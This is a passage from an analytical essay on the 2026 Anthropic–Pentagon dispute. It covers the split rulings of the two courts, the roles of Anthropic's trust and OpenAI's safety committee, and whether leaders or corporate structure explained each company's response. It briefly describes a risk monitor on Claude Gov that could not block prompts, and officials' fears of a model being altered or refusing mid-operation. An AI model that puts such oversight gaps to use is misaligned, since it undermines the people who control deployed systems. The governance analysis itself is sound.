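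Technical controls could make up for loose wording if OpenAI's model refuses improper requests and the Pentagon respects the refusals. Outsiders can't judge this, because the government redacted the "System Oversight" section of the agreement. Anthropic had firmer written terms, but its technical controls may have been weaker than those OpenAI claimed. The court record describes a monitor on Claude Gov, Anthropic's national security model, that scored the risk of each prompt but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Mowshowitz describes stronger monitoring, but the government didn't dispute the court's version.

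### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond before acting.

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated after the public orders. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government had since backed away from its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The remaining reason was a lack of "trust",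 which the government based partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, however, refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized his decision.

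On September 25, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorized, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

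The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors' other business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

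### What the trust and the committee did

In her statement of the facts, Lin names Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, as participants in the crucial meeting. She doesn't mention the company's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which can elect a majority of the board. The trustees may have discussed the ultimatum in private, but her account gives no reason to credit them with the refusal. In February, the trust had also still not elected that majority.

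The trust may still have made the refusal safer for Amodei. Fortune (2026) found Anthropic's investors divided, although many supported the company. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap "did not agree" with its position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Investors with such objections couldn't easily have replaced the board, because the trust had the right to elect most of it. There is no sign that any tried, so the dispute didn't test that protection.

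At OpenAI, the obvious body to examine the contract was the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Nothing public showed whether it did. In September, the Not For Private Gain coalition was still asking OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract or had any say in it, and to publish the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Without the resolution, outsiders can't tell whether the permitted uses of a model count as a safety and security matter.

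The negotiations ran from Wednesday to Friday, which gave the committee's part-time members little time to read a contract, let alone question anyone about it. They may have had more time after OpenAI signed, because its models weren't yet ready for classified networks. They could then have reviewed the model and its refusals, but the company would already have agreed to how the model could be used.

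Public criticism had a more visible effect than either body. OpenAI published part of its contract language, lawyers criticized it, and within three days Altman announced tighter wording. He blamed the rush, so the criticism may not have been the only cause.

### Conviction or corporate form?

Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA thinks that the leaders mattered and the structures didn't. LexBlog carries the abstract of his paper, *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*. Goldblatt argues that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation (PBC) for businesses that want to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with a public purpose and used the form to make profit legitimate. In his view, this turns the law's protections around:

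- The freedom to depart from profit for the sake of a mission becomes freedom to depart from the mission for the sake of profit.
- The shield that protects directors from paying damages covers the decisions that most need policing.
- OpenAI's mission is so broad that nobody can tell whether its directors have balanced it properly against profit.

Goldblatt treats the Pentagon dispute as a test of these structures. OpenAI had the most elaborate mission controls of any frontier developer but didn't visibly resist. Anthropic had less elaborate controls and a leader willing to risk the company. He concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference. He argues that structure can't prevent a governance failure but can make one "visible, costly, and subject to external response".

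His legal argument is weaker for safety decisions than for others, because OpenAI's mission-only rule leaves directors no profit motive to weigh when they decide on safety. But the mission's breadth is still a problem, because it leaves room for the national-security argument.

The timing of Amodei's refusal supports the view that he acted from conviction. Hegseth had spelled out the penalties two days earlier, so Amodei knew he was risking much more than one contract. But he may also have doubted that Hegseth would impose them, or expected the courts to intervene.

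Another possible explanation is the companies' commercial positions. Claude was the only large language model working on classified networks, according to Mowshowitz, so Anthropic had reason to hope that the Pentagon would compromise, but it also had more military business to lose than OpenAI did. OpenAI could take over business that Anthropic was losing, although Altman said he was trying to calm the dispute. Commercial interest therefore explains OpenAI's signature better than Anthropic's refusal.

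How each company came to have its leaders also matters. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they feared that commercial pressure was diverting it from its mission, and suggests that principles may motivate Anthropic's employees unusually strongly. The founders then designed the trust, so the structure may be a result of their convictions. At OpenAI, the directors appointed by the foundation could choose a chief executive more willing to refuse a customer, though the staff revolt of 2023 shows how disruptive a change of leader can be. The influence of leaders' convictions is therefore hard to separate from that of the company's structure. When Anthropic next needs a chief executive, directors elected by the trust will probably have a large say in whether it chooses someone like Amodei.

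Goldblatt's stress test also compares only two companies. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said shortly before the deadline that three others, Google, Meta and xAI, had been willing to accept the Pentagon's policy.

| Developer | Does a body with a mission choose most directors? | Response to "all lawful" terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if the trust fills its seats | Refused two uses |
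| OpenAI | Yes, the nonprofit appoints them all | Accepted, with clauses on weapons and surveillance |
| Google | No | Willing |
| Meta | No | Willing |
| xAI | No | Willing |

Anthropic, the only one of the five companies to refuse, was one of the two with a mission-based body behind its board. This is no real evidence that structure helped, because a company picked at random from the five would have had a 2 in 5 chance of being one of those two. Goldblatt's explanation has the same problem, since anything that sets Anthropic apart explains a single refusal equally well, whether that is its founders, its staff, its trust or its place on classified networks.

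His claim that structure makes failure visible fits this case poorly. The public learned about the dispute because Amodei and Hegseth argued openly and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure, yet seven months later its critics couldn't find out whether its safety committee had seen the contract.

### Pressure that rules about revenue don't reach

The two sides disagreed about permitted uses, not about a test score or a danger rating, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The episode is therefore evidence of how companies respond to a powerful customer, not of how accurately they measure risk. A developer can resist the Pentagon and still assess its models badly. That same spring, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Likewise, OpenAI's signature isn't evidence that it softened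 an assessment.

The dispute touched on risk assessment when Amodei told the Pentagon, a customer, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He said this unwelcome judgment came from training and testing the model. If Lin is right, the government then punished the company for making its criticism public. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told her court that the government's actions could chill professional debate about the technology and its potential for catastrophic misuse. The episode gives developers a reason to keep similar judgments vague.

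In the Washington ruling, Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. If the Pentagon can treat a model's refusals as a supply-chain risk, a developer that strengthens them could lose its place as a supplier.

Most safeguards proposed for developers assume that the danger is the lure of a contract. A company that walks away from a contract loses its value, but a state can also impose penalties unrelated to the contract. That is why Anthropic estimated that its possible losses were about ten times larger for the whole business than for defense work alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

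A firewall can hide a contract's value from the people who test models, but it can't hide government pressure that the president posts about publicly. Giving up defense sales wouldn't have protected Anthropic's other business either, because Hegseth's order covered contractors' purchases that had nothing to do with the military. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore money on safety questions would still let them give in, because they could reasonably decide that the mission would suffer more if the government crippled the company or took control of its model.

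Protection against this kind of pressure has to come mostly from outside the company. So far it has come from the courts, and two of them have disagreed. Regulators could help if they were independent of the officials applying the pressure, but the same person can be both. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, also helps lead the White House task force behind the developers' audit pledges.
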